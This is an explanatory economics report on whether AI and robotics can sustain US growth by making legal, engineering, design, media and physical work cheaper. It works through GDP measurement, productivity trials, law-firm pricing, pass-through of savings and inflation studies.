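# Whether AI and robotics can sustain US economic growth by making labour-intensive work cheaper

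## The claim, its premises and the measures used to judge it

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services a country produces. It can come from more work or from more output per hour, and the United States had both for most of the period since the Second World War. Its workforce has now almost stopped growing. Some economists, officials and executives expect artificial intelligence (AI) and robots to make up for the slowdown.

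In its strongest form, the argument has two stages. First, AI can take over much of the work in engineering, design, law and media production without new machinery, because that work consists largely of handling text, images and numbers. The price of a contract or an advertisement then falls. Later, once AI can control robots well enough, they take over much of the work in manufacturing, warehousing and transport, and prices fall there too. Customers spend what they save on other things, which displaced workers produce, so national output keeps rising even though the number of workers barely grows.

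### Who makes the claim, and how much growth they expect

*Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, from the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), comes closest to stating the claim in full. It covers both knowledge work and physical systems, including driverless trucks and trains, restaurant robots, and factories that assemble smartphones with hardly any staff. It illustrates the mechanism with legal work. If half of legal jobs were automated, legal services would become cheaper, consumers would have more money for restaurant meals or fishing boats, and that spending would create work for the people the law firms laid off. The growth ITIF hopes for is modest. US output per hour rose 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has risen 1.6 percent a year since, and ITIF thinks AI could bring the rate back towards 2.3 percent.

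The growth economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, divides the work in the same way, with AI for cognitive tasks and AI plus advanced robots for physical ones. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will speed up, but expects a long delay while people are still needed for some steps. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, predicted in a 2026 Davos conversation published by the World Economic Forum that nearly free AI and ubiquitous robots would expand the world economy beyond all precedent.

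Kevin Warsh made a version of the claim in a November 2025 op-ed, quoted by The Stanford Review, before he became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He wrote that AI would push inflation down and real pay up, and that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would double living standards within a generation. This would happen only if the extra point were added to existing growth. Growth of 1 percent a year adds up to about 28 percent over 25 years, but going from 2 percent to 3 percent cuts the doubling time from 35 years to a little under 24.

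Warsh has been more cautious since taking office. In his August speech to central bankers, *In Our Time* (2026), he still saw a rising potential for "substantially higher growth", but left open whether and when AI would bring a sustained rise in productivity. Other Fed officials do not want to rely on such a rise. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, called it risky to count on future productivity growth to solve today's inflation, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

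Some forecasters treat AI mainly as a way to offset the economic effects of an ageing population. The Conference Board, a business research group, expects US growth of 1.9 percent a year from 2025 to 2039, down from 2.4 percent since 2000. In the Axios article *The U.S. economy is slowing, but AI might stem the tide*, the group's economist Yelena Shulyatyeva places more hope in AI used in manufacturing, construction and similar sectors than in chatbots. In an April 2026 piece that Advisor Perspectives reposted, the columnist Allison Schrager called a jump in productivity the "only hope" for a country with an ageing population and heavy debts, and said it would have to deliver growth of 2.5 or perhaps 3 percent a year.

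"Sustaining growth" can mean anything from maintaining the past growth rate with fewer new workers to growing much faster. For the claim to hold, AI and robotics must at least maintain the past rate, and most of the evidence concerns whether they can.

### The measures

Musk also predicts "significant deflation" because he expects the output of goods and services to grow faster than the money supply (Fortune, 2025). If prices fell, GDP in dollars could shrink even while factories produced more than ever. Judging the argument therefore requires separating dollar values from quantities, which the example of a very small economy can illustrate.

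Suppose a town has one baker and one lawyer, and its households buy 10,000 loaves at $4 and 100 wills at $600 in a year. Nominal GDP, the value of final output at the prices people actually pay, is $40,000 plus $60,000, or $100,000. Final output is whatever goes to consumers, investment, government or export. The lawyer also draws up a $5,000 lease for the bakery. This is intermediate output, which the baker uses up in making bread. Statisticians do not count it again because the price of the bread already covers it. This matters for the AI argument because businesses buy a great deal of legal and engineering work. When that work gets cheaper, households can benefit only through the price or quantity of something else.

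Next year the town makes the same loaves and wills, but every price is 5 percent higher, so nominal GDP rises to $105,000. A price index, or deflator, measures the average change in prices. If it was 100 in the first year, it is now 105. Dividing nominal GDP by 1.05 gives real GDP, the volume of output, which is still $100,000 in first-year prices. For the US as a whole, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which makes forecasts for Congress, projected in January that nominal GDP would grow 4.8 percent in 2026 and real GDP 2.2 percent, with higher prices accounting for the difference.

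Now suppose instead that in the second year AI halves the price of a will to $300, bread stays at $4, and households buy 150 wills. Nominal GDP falls by 15 percent to $85,000, but real GDP, valued at the old prices, rises by 30 percent to $130,000.

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. If the baker and the lawyer together work 4,000 hours in each of the two years, it rises from $25 to $32.50 an hour. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a primer from the research organisation RAND, splits growth in labour productivity into three parts. A better-trained baker raises labour quality. A second oven is capital deepening, meaning more or better equipment for each hour of work. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part that extra labour and capital do not explain, such as when the baker reorganises the day and gets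 more bread from the same oven, hours and skill. Sytsma warns that a burst of investment can temporarily raise output per hour without any underlying improvement, giving a false impression of the long-term trend. The warning is relevant now because companies are spending heavily on data centres.

Real income is what a person's or a country's income can buy. The baker still takes in $40,000, but wills now cost half as much, so the baker's real income has risen. The lawyer now takes in $45,000 from wills, down from $60,000, and bread costs the same as before, so the lawyer is worse off even though the town as a whole produces more.

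Economists also distinguish a level effect from a growth effect. Suppose the town's output normally grows 2 percent a year. A new tool has a level effect if it makes output 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, after which growth returns to 2 percent. It has a growth effect if it raises the growth rate itself, say from 2 to 3 percent. Output under the growth effect would overtake output under the level effect in about ten years, and the gap would keep widening.

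A level effect is easy to mistake for a lasting increase in the growth rate while it is still under way. ITIF cites an MIT estimate that AI could automate 11.7 percent of the labour market, and calculates that this would add about 1.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it happened over a decade. Measured growth would be faster for those ten years, but the extra 1.2 points would disappear in the eleventh unless a new source of growth replaced them.

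### Why US growth now depends on productivity

Output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour, by definition. When both change by small amounts, the growth rates nearly add up:

growth in real output ≈ growth in hours + growth in output per hour

If hours grow 0.3 percent and output per hour grows 1.7 percent, GDP grows 2.005 percent, so adding the two rates is accurate enough. Forecasters often use the number of workers instead of hours, which works as long as the average working week does not change. The economist Dean Baker does this, adding employment growth of 0.3 percent a year, which official projections imply, to the CBO's productivity growth figure of 1.6 percent to get GDP growth of about 1.9 percent. Musk's formula for a robot economy, "the average productivity per robot times the number of robots", is the same identity with machines in place of workers. It is appealing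 because a factory can produce robots much faster than a country can raise and train people.

Employment growth used to contribute much of the growth in US potential output, which is what the economy can produce at a sustainable pace. In the staff estimates behind the Federal Reserve's *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026), potential output grew 3.2 percent in 1975, with employment contributing 2.7 percentage points and productivity 0.5. The economy could therefore grow even through a decade of weak productivity growth. The same estimates put potential labour force growth at 0.04 percent in 2026, down from 1.1 percent in 2024. With 1975's productivity growth, today's economy would grow by about half a percent a year.

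Part of the drop in 2026 comes from a collapse in population growth that may not last, so longer-term projections are a safer guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that the labour force will grow from 170.8 million people in 2025 to 176.3 million in 2035, or 0.3 percent a year, compared with 0.8 percent a year in the decade before. It expects the number of workers under 25 to fall by 9 percent and the number aged 75 or over to rise by two thirds. Immigration is the main uncertainty in any such projection. Without it, the population would start to shrink in 2030, according to CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026).

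The natural yardstick is the long-run rate that Jones cites. US output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the computer. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), CBO projects that potential real GDP will grow 2.1 percent a year until 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. CBO also expects the population to grow 0.3 percent a year over the coming decade, so potential output per person would grow about 1.5 percent a year in the later period, half a point below the historical rate.

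That forecast already includes about 0.1 percentage points a year from AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). If nothing else changed, AI would have to contribute about 0.6 points a year, six times what CBO assumes, to bring growth per person in the 2030s back to 2 percent. By the identity, with population and labour force both growing 0.3 percent a year, output per hour would have to rise about 2 percent a year. That is faster than the 1.6 percent average since 2007 but slower than the 2.3 percent average of the six decades before, so the minimum version of the claim is not outlandish.

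BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) assume that productivity will follow its historical pattern, because the agency has no data on how AI's effects will differ between industries. According to its technical note, if AI raised productivity equally everywhere, GDP would be higher and employment the same. The projections are best read as a baseline for an economy in which AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, not as evidence against a larger effect.

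### The six premises

The claim that cheaper legal work and robot warehouses can lead to sustained national growth depends on six premises. The whole argument fails if the first is false, but if only the fifth is false, the country still becomes richer and then returns to its old growth rate.

1. Machines can do the work at much lower cost. Musk points out that the cost of AI is already falling from month to month. The main objection is that doing a task is not the same as finishing a job, and that people will still have to check the result and answer for it.

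2. The saving reaches buyers. Economists call the share of a cost reduction that shows up in the price its pass-through. ITIF relies on competition here: nobody will pay $5,000 for a television when a rival sells one for $500. But a firm with few rivals, or with a licence that keeps rivals out, can leave its price where it is and keep the difference.

3. Real output then rises, either because people buy more of the cheap thing or because released labour, the working time that a task no longer needs, makes something else. ITIF's example is the 176,000 people who work in car body repair. If safer cars crash less, those people could mend roads or build houses. Sceptics answer that people want only so many contracts and films, and that displaced workers may end up in less productive jobs or in none.

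4. The affected sectors are large enough to matter. A 90 percent fall in the cost of something that takes up 1 percent of national spending saves 0.9 percent of that spending. The worry is that law, design and media are too small, and that spending drifts towards services where productivity rises slowly, a pattern known as the cost disease.

5. The gains continue year after year. This is the premise that the word "sustain" depends on, and even ITIF's theory of long technological waves gives each wave only 20 to 30 years of strong growth. The objection is that a cost near zero has little further to fall, and that the essential tasks machines cannot do, which Jones calls weak links, then hold everything else back.

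6. Incomes and spending keep up with output. ITIF calculates that automating half of all jobs would double US income per person, from $73,400 to $146,800, and expects people to spend the money on bigger houses and smaller school classes. That figure is an average. If most of the gain goes to the owners of AI models, chips and power plants, the households that would have bought the extra output may not have the money for it.

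## Do AI tools make engineering, design, legal and media work cheaper to buy?

The growth argument starts from the premises that machines can do office work at much lower cost and that the saving reaches the buyer. Testing these premises on a legal contract, for example, requires separating the cost of drafting it, the total cost of providing it and the price the client pays. The total cost also covers a lawyer's time checking the draft and talking to the client, and insurance against mistakes. The price can stay the same even if both costs fall. Experiments mostly measure how long a task takes and price statistics mostly track invoices, so researchers usually have to infer how time saved on a task affects the cost of the finished work and the price charged for it.

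### From a free task to a lower price

Suppose a structural engineer's report costs $1,000 to produce, including $400 for the calculations. If AI makes the calculations free, the report still costs $600, because the site visit, the meetings and the engineer's signature cost as much as before.

Under full competition, the price falls from $1,000, which just covered the cost, to $600, because a firm that charged more would lose its clients to one that didn't. The cost of the task has fallen by 100 percent and the price by 40 percent. Better AI cannot lower the price further unless it takes over some of the other work.

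Without competition, the price depends on how buyers react. The only engineer in a region might charge $1,500 for a report that costs $1,000 to produce, until AI tools cut that cost to $600. If the law requires every client to have a report and each can afford at most $1,500, the engineer will keep charging $1,500 and earn $900 per report instead of $500. Usually, though, clients drop out gradually as the price rises. If demand falls in a straight line and reaches zero at $2,000, the most profitable price is halfway between the cost and $2,000. That price falls from $1,500 to $1,300, so clients get half of the $400 saving.

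| Market | Price before | Price after | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition | $1,000 | $600 | 100% |
| One seller, straight-line demand | $1,500 | $1,300 | 50% |
| One seller, every client will pay $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | 0% |

This assumes that nobody needs to check the AI's figures. If checking costs $100, the report costs $700 to produce, and a client in the competitive market pays $700 for it.

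### Software

The best-known figure on AI and programming was for years from GitHub's own researchers, who reported that developers finished a task 55 percent faster with the company's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, traces the figure to 95 people doing a single two-hour exercise. A randomised trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found a smaller average gain of 26 percent, according to the summary in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

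In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks with AI, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). The developers picked tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first experiment now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though the true effect could be zero in both groups. METR thinks the gain is probably larger than these estimates, because 30 to 50 percent of developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

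Field data from 2026 point to larger effects. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studies engineers at Microsoft who began using AI agents that can write and run code semi-independently. Over four months, adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests (bundles of code changes added to the main program) than the researchers' model predicted from the output of colleagues who never used the tools. The engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools.

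The best evidence on the cost of finished software comes from a mid-sized company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of its developers. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice, and the company came close to its target in the tenth month. But each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo or fix did not rise, so lighter checking does not seem to have made the average change worse. But the number that went wrong grew, because each developer made nearly twice as many changes. Hidden problems in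 a large program can also take years to surface, and the data end in April 2026. He, Agarwal and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound because the company put no limit on the use of AI tools.

A company has to subtract the cost of AI from whatever it saves on programmers' time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that the heaviest user at Meta averaged 281 billion tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure use) in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, that could have cost more than $1.4 million, though few people use anything like that much.

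AI tools have not made software cheaper for US consumers. *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026) reports that consumer prices for computer software and accessories rose by a record 17 percent in the year to June 2026, and links higher prices for a range of tech products to demand created by the AI build-out. The figure is weak evidence of what companies pay for custom programs, but it fits the way firms sell packaged software. An extra copy costs almost nothing to produce, so the price depends mainly on what customers will pay and how hard it is for them to switch.

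### Product and building design

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials of AI in product development, in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed new product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it, and took about 16 percent less time than people working alone without AI. That is a big saving on one stage of the work, which comes before engineering the product, testing it and setting up the production line.

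Procter & Gamble designs its products in-house, so this saving doesn't lower anyone's bill for design work. Buyers benefit only if the detergent gets cheaper or better. Design is a small part of what a bottle of detergent costs, so even cutting the design cost to zero would be hard to notice in the retail price.

When AI reduces the time architects and consulting engineers spend on drawings, their fees may not fall as much, for two reasons. First, US states generally require a licensed professional to seal the plans for larger buildings and other structures. That person is responsible for errors long after the building opens, and has to review an AI's drawings as carefully as a junior colleague's. Second, many architects charge a percentage of the construction cost. At 8 percent, the design of a $5 million building costs $400,000 whether the drawings take 3,000 hours or 2,000. The client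 pays less only by negotiating a lower percentage or finding an architect who offers one.

### Legal work

In a 2025 trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, law students carried out six realistic legal tasks with and without AI. Two tools saved them between 12 and 37 percent of their time, depending on the task, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). One of them, Vincent AI, improved the quality of their work only modestly. The kind of help also matters. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of key passages cut the time needed for a legal complaint by 30 percent, with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. In the paper's own randomised trial, people who used a purpose-built AI tool to review debt cases in which the defendant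 never responded were faster and more accurate.

Whole assignments are harder for AI than single tasks. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) brings together several tests of legal AI. Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for a company that publishes some of these tests, but the results used here come from others. On the Legal Agent Benchmark of the legal software company Harvey, one model met about 83 percent of the individual requirements. In a separate run in October 2026, the best model met every requirement on only about a quarter of the tasks. Both figures can be true because missing one requirement is enough to fail a task. If an assignment has ten requirements, and the AI has an independent 83 percent chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only about 16 percent of the time. A lawyer still has to find the errors in the rest. However,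 the technology is improving quickly. In May the best score for complete tasks was about 7 percent.

Some people now do without a lawyer. Excluding prisoners' petitions, the share of US federal civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer rose from 11.6 percent in the 2022 fiscal year to 16.8 percent in 2025. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, most of which have always been filed without a lawyer. They estimated that the share rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the petitions, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The increase was largest in areas such as civil rights, where the plaintiff has to write a proper complaint. AI has cut the price of a draft to almost nothing for these people, but the finished service may be worse, since there is some evidence that judges dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often.

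Companies that hire leading law firms are paying more than ever. The 100 highest-earning US firms, known as the Am Law 100, raised their hourly rates by about 9 percent in 2025 and took in 13 percent more revenue, while hours hardly grew at the 50 of them for which Zhang and colleagues have data. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, rates rose 7.0 percent across the market, according to Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026), and almost 10 percent at the Am Law 100, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute. Law360 Pulse's *Associate Rates Hit $2,500 Per Hour, Outpacing Partner Hikes* reports that the most expensive associates (lawyers below partner level) now charge close to $2,500 an hour, and that associates' rates are rising faster than partners'. This is surprising, because associates do much of the drafting and research that AI is supposed to make cheap.

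Higher hourly rates don't necessarily make legal work more expensive, because the bill also depends on how many hours the work takes. A time saving of about 8 percent would cancel out a 9 percent rise in rates. If lawyers saved 12 to 37 percent of their time on everything they did, and billed only for the hours they worked, the same job would cost clients 4 to 31 percent less even at the higher rate. The trials covered only a handful of tasks, so savings that large shouldn't be expected across all legal work. Finding out whether legal work has become more expensive would require the total bills for comparable jobs before and after AI, which can't be worked out from rates or revenue.

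### Advertising, translation, film and illustration

In a 2025 experiment, *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral had 2,310 people create adverts for a think tank, working either with another person or with an AI agent. Those paired with an AI produced 60 percent more per person, so each advert took 37.5 percent less labour. Their text was better and their images were worse, and the adverts from both kinds of team performed about equally well online. A company's advertising budget would shrink by much less, because it also covers the space in which the adverts appear.

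In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) tested how much 300 professional translators benefited from more capable AI models. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators finished about 12 percent faster and got somewhat higher marks for quality. AI probably comes closer to delivering a finished product in translation than in any other media work, at least when an occasional mistake does no harm. For a drug leaflet or a contract, somebody has to check the translation against the original line by line, which can take up much of the time saved.

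Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said in July 2025 that generative AI had let the makers of the series *The Eternaut* finish a shot of a collapsing building ten times faster than with conventional visual effects, and that the show could not otherwise have afforded the shot. Viewers therefore got a better scene for the same subscription, but this did not leave them with more money to spend on other things, which is what the growth argument relies on.

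Freelance platforms are closer to the competitive case in the table, because anyone can bid for a job and clients can compare offers within minutes. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied Upwork after the release of ChatGPT. Freelancers in the most affected writing occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. Designers and illustrators saw similar declines after the first good image generators appeared. Earnings fell by more than the number of jobs, so the average job paid about 3 percent less. Clients may have paid less for the same work or ordered less work per job, and the study covers only the first months of the technology. Even so, it is the clearest sign in any of the four fields that buyers spent less.

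### What keeps the saving from the client

Hourly billing gets much of the blame when savings from AI don't reach clients. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) reports that most large law firms still use it despite heavy spending on AI. In principle, hourly billing passes savings on automatically. If a structural report takes ten hours at $100 an hour and AI saves four of them, the bill drops to $600. But the firm loses $400 in revenue, so it may fill the free hours with other work, raise its rate to about $167 an hour, or not use the tool. Under a fixed fee, the firm has a strong reason to use AI, but it keeps the saving until a client bargains or a rival undercuts it. In Britain, a growing share of legal work carries fixed or value-based fees, according to LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026). That should speed up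 the use of AI, but whether it also lowers prices depends on competition.

Licensing limits competition because the people best placed to undercut an expensive profession with AI often need that profession's permission. A software company may sell contract templates, but in most US states it cannot represent clients in court or own a law firm, and it cannot seal a building plan without a licensed engineer. Licences exist for good reasons, mainly to protect buyers who cannot judge the work themselves.

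Liability and doubts about quality reinforce each other. A client may not discover a badly written clause until a dispute years later, so clients rely on a firm's reputation instead of inspecting the work. When a mistake could cost $100 million, saving $50,000 on fees is a poor reason to switch. Some clients also forbid their law firms to use AI on certain matters, or require them to ask first. Zhang and colleagues model clients as allowing AI only when the expected benefit exceeds a risk that grows with the amount at stake, which would make AI least welcome where fees are highest. They have not shown that clients really behave this way.

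In the same model, cheaper rivals can push a top firm's price up. Suppose that for every dollar the firm adds to its hourly price, it loses 0.2 percent of its high-stakes matters and 0.5 percent of its routine matters. Its most profitable markup over cost is 1 divided by the average of these two sensitivities, weighted by how much of each kind of work it does. With an even mix, the average is 0.0035 and the markup is $286. If AI then improves the offers of cheaper firms, and routine matters shrink to a fifth of the top firm's work, the average falls to 0.0026 and the markup rises to $385. If an hour costs the firm $400, its price rises from $686 to $785, even though its hourly cost hasn't changed. The firm does less work but charges more for it because many of its most price-sensitive clients have left.

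Those clients are better off. Top firms charge more than $1,000 an hour and other firms roughly $600, so moving a matter to a cheaper firm saves about 40 percent if it takes the same number of hours. Clients can therefore spend less even while every firm raises its rates. Some evidence suggests this is happening. Midsize firms' hours grew by about 5 percent in the second half of 2025, and among 41 large firms, those with lower revenue per lawyer tended to have adopted AI more thoroughly. But clients began moving work to cheaper firms well before generative AI, and by early 2026 the Thomson Reuters Institute was reporting weak demand at midsize firms.

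Clients can also threaten to do the work themselves, but the threat is credible only if they have enough of it. Suppose an in-house team costs $300,000 a year plus $4,000 per contract, while a law firm charges $10,000 per contract. The team pays for itself at 50 contracts a year. If AI cuts the in-house cost per contract to $2,000, the threshold falls to about 38, but it returns to 50 if the law firm lowers its price to $8,000. A client with fewer than 50 contracts a year would then still buy from outside and pay 20 percent less. There is no sign yet of a rush to hire in-house lawyers, who made up 28.7 percent of lawyers employed in the private sector in 2019 and 29.0 percent in 2024.

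Savings from AI may not reach clients. Workers often take productivity gains as higher wages, and firms may keep them as profit, according to a July commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026). Law firms' average profit grew by 13 percent in 2025 and their spending on staff by 8.2 percent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Thomson Reuters' State of the US Legal Market report* (2026), which also reports the strongest growth in demand since the global financial crisis. With that much demand, firms could probably have raised rates without AI.

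### Have prices risen faster where AI could do more of the work?

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) finds that prices rose faster in industries that do a lot of office work, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were making that work cheaper to buy. The study, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, scores industries by how much their workers' jobs consist of thinking creatively, getting and processing information, and analysing data. It then compares producer prices in the top and bottom fifths of industries before and after the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

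Annual inflation in the exposed industries rose by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points relative to the others, depending on the statistical method. The calculation accounts for permanent differences between industries, shocks common to all of them in a given quarter, each industry's long-run trend, and the prices of energy and other inputs.

Abo-Zaid explains the result with a model in which AI pulls prices in both directions. Leaving out some detail, the effect of more AI on a firm's price is

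(γ − ψ + λχ) / (1 + λσ)

Here ψ is the productivity gain, which lowers costs. γ is the increase in the firm's markup, for instance because AI helps it work out how much each customer will pay. χ is the extra demand that AI brings, and λ is how steeply costs rise when the firm produces more. σ is how strongly customers react to price, which dampens the whole effect. With invented values of 0.3 for ψ, 0.1 for γ, 0.6 for χ, 0.5 for λ and 2 for σ, a 10 percent increase in AI use lowers the cost of a given amount of output by 3 percent but raises the price by 0.5 percent. Without the markup and demand effects, the price would fall by 1.5 percent.

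A fuller version of the model adds the costs of adopting AI, such as computing power and electricity. Abo-Zaid thinks adoption costs, including retraining and reorganisation, are the most natural explanation for the industry results, but acknowledges that the data cannot separate the possible causes.

A more basic problem is that the exposure score is based on the work people do, not on whether an industry uses AI. The comparison can therefore show that prices rose faster in industries with many analysts and writers, but not that AI was the reason. Something else that affected those industries after 2022, such as delayed pay rises after the pandemic, could have produced the same pattern. One of Abo-Zaid's methods tries to isolate the effect of AI by combining the exposure score with a measure of national AI activity, but a hidden cause correlated with exposure would distort that estimate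 too.

In a robustness check, Abo-Zaid scores industries by the jobs they had in 2007 instead of 2019, and the estimates rise to between 1.4 and 2.2 points. Abo-Zaid argues that the older data give a cleaner comparison because they predate early adjustments to AI. But if job data from 15 years before ChatGPT predict industries' later inflation better than recent data do, the cause may be some long-standing feature of those industries rather than AI.

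Even a causal estimate would show only how prices in exposed industries changed relative to prices in the others. If AI lowered prices by 1 percent in exposed industries and by 2 percent in the others, this method would show higher inflation in the exposed ones.

The paper also estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to overall US inflation. It compares quarterly inflation with an index of AI investment, equipment, data centres and patents, and Abo-Zaid describes the result as an association. Investment and equipment show the largest effects and patents almost none, which suggests that the estimate mostly reflects the cost of building AI. In *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, O'Trakoun (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, looks for that cost in producer prices such as those of semiconductors. Goldman Sachs attributes AI's effect on inflation to memory chips,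 software and electricity, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports. Engineering, design, legal and media contracts could still become cheaper while chip prices rise.

Studies that measure actual AI use tend to find lower inflation where AI use is higher. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis ranked 61 industries by businesses' reported use of AI. In 2022 and 2023, relative to earlier trends, prices in the top quarter grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than in the rest. A study of the European Union by Borowski, Fidrmuc and Jaworski, which Abo-Zaid cites, also links greater AI use to lower producer-price inflation.

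Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference, and the timing makes that explanation doubtful. They count 2022 as a year of AI use, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of November. Much of 2022's inflation came from energy and materials, which make up a larger share of costs for a steel mill than for a consultancy. As those prices eased, wages kept pushing up the cost of services. Office-based industries could therefore look cheap in a comparison that starts in January 2022 and expensive in one that starts that autumn, even if AI had no effect. This cannot fully explain Abo-Zaid's result, which adjusts for energy and input costs, but it may account for part of the gap between the two studies. A more direct test would need data on each industry's AI spending, which Highfill and Samuels want statisticians to collect, and price indexes that separate improvements in a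 service, such as legal work, from increases in its price.

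## When a service becomes cheaper, does the economy produce more?

Suppose the price of legal documents collapses, as the growth argument assumes. Clients save money, but whether the country produces more depends on how many more documents they order and on what the people who used to draft the documents do next.

### An economy of 100 workers

In a hypothetical economy, 10 workers draft legal documents and 90 make everything else. Each worker makes one unit a year, which households buy for $1, so nominal and real GDP are both $100. AI then cuts the price of documents to almost zero, while everything else still costs $1.

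In Case A, households use the same ten documents as before and the ten drafters find no other work. Nominal GDP falls to $90. Real GDP doesn't rise, because the economy still produces ten documents and 90 other goods. The other 90 workers are better off, since each used to spend 10 cents of every dollar on documents and can now spend it on something else. But their total gain equals the drafters' loss. In ITIF's example, legal clients spend their savings on restaurant meals. In Case A, the clients save $10, but the drafters have $10 less to spend, and restaurants can serve more meals only if some of the drafters work in them.

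In Case B, the drafters do find such work. The economy now makes ten documents and 100 other goods. At the old prices, output rises from $100 to $110, or 10 percent. At the new prices, it rises from $90 to $100, or 11.1 percent.

In Case C, households use 20 documents instead of 10, but the drafters stay idle. Measured at the old prices, output again rises by 10 percent, from $100 to $110. Measured at the new prices, it doesn't rise, because the extra documents are worth nothing and the economy makes no more of anything else.

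Neither set of prices is the right one, so the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the GDP figures, uses an average of the two called the Fisher index. It multiplies the two growth factors (1.10 for a rise of 10 percent, 1.00 for no change) and takes the square root:

Fisher growth factor = √(factor at old prices × factor at new prices)

For Case C, that is √(1.10 × 1.00), or about 1.049, a rise of 4.9 percent. A rough check gives a similar figure. Nobody bought the extra ten documents at $1, so each must be worth less than $1 to its user, but more than nothing, because the user still chose to get it. If the values are spread evenly between zero and $1, they average 50 cents, so the ten documents are worth $5, or 5 percent of the original GDP.

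| Case | Documents | Other goods | Nominal GDP | Growth at old prices | Growth at new prices | Fisher growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same use, drafters idle | 10 | 90 | $90 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B: same use, drafters move | 10 | 100 | $100 | 10% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| C: double use, drafters idle | 20 | 90 | $90 | 10% | 0% | 4.9% |
| B and C together | 20 | 100 | $100 | 20% | 11.1% | 15.5% |

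A lower price alone does not raise output. The price of documents falls by the same amount in every row, but real growth ranges from zero to 15.5 percent.

Most real services will still need some human work. Suppose AI only halves the labour in each document, and the price falls to 50 cents. If households then buy 20 documents, all ten drafters keep their jobs and real GDP rises by 7.6 percent on the Fisher index. If households still buy ten, five drafters have to find other work before output can grow. The gain therefore depends less on people changing jobs when buyers respond more strongly to a lower price.

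### How much more do people buy?

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. If a 10 percent price cut leads clients to buy 20 percent more, the elasticity is 2, and total spending rises by 8 percent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If they buy only 5 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5, and spending falls by 5.5 percent. The dividing line is an elasticity of 1, where spending stays about the same.

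The same line separates industries that add workers from industries that shed them. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives this for a competitive industry, in which any saving in labour lowers the price:

growth in employment ≈ (elasticity − 1) × growth in output per worker

A 1 percent rise in output per worker increases employment by about 1 percent if the price elasticity of demand is 2, and reduces it by half a percent if the elasticity is 0.5. Faster technical progress makes either effect larger but does not change its direction.

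The formula works only while people still do part of the job. Once a machine does all of it, extra customers create no work for people in that occupation. Full automation of an occupation used to be rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas therefore looks at the number of tasks in a job as well as the elasticity of demand, and he worries more than most people about trucking and warehouse work.

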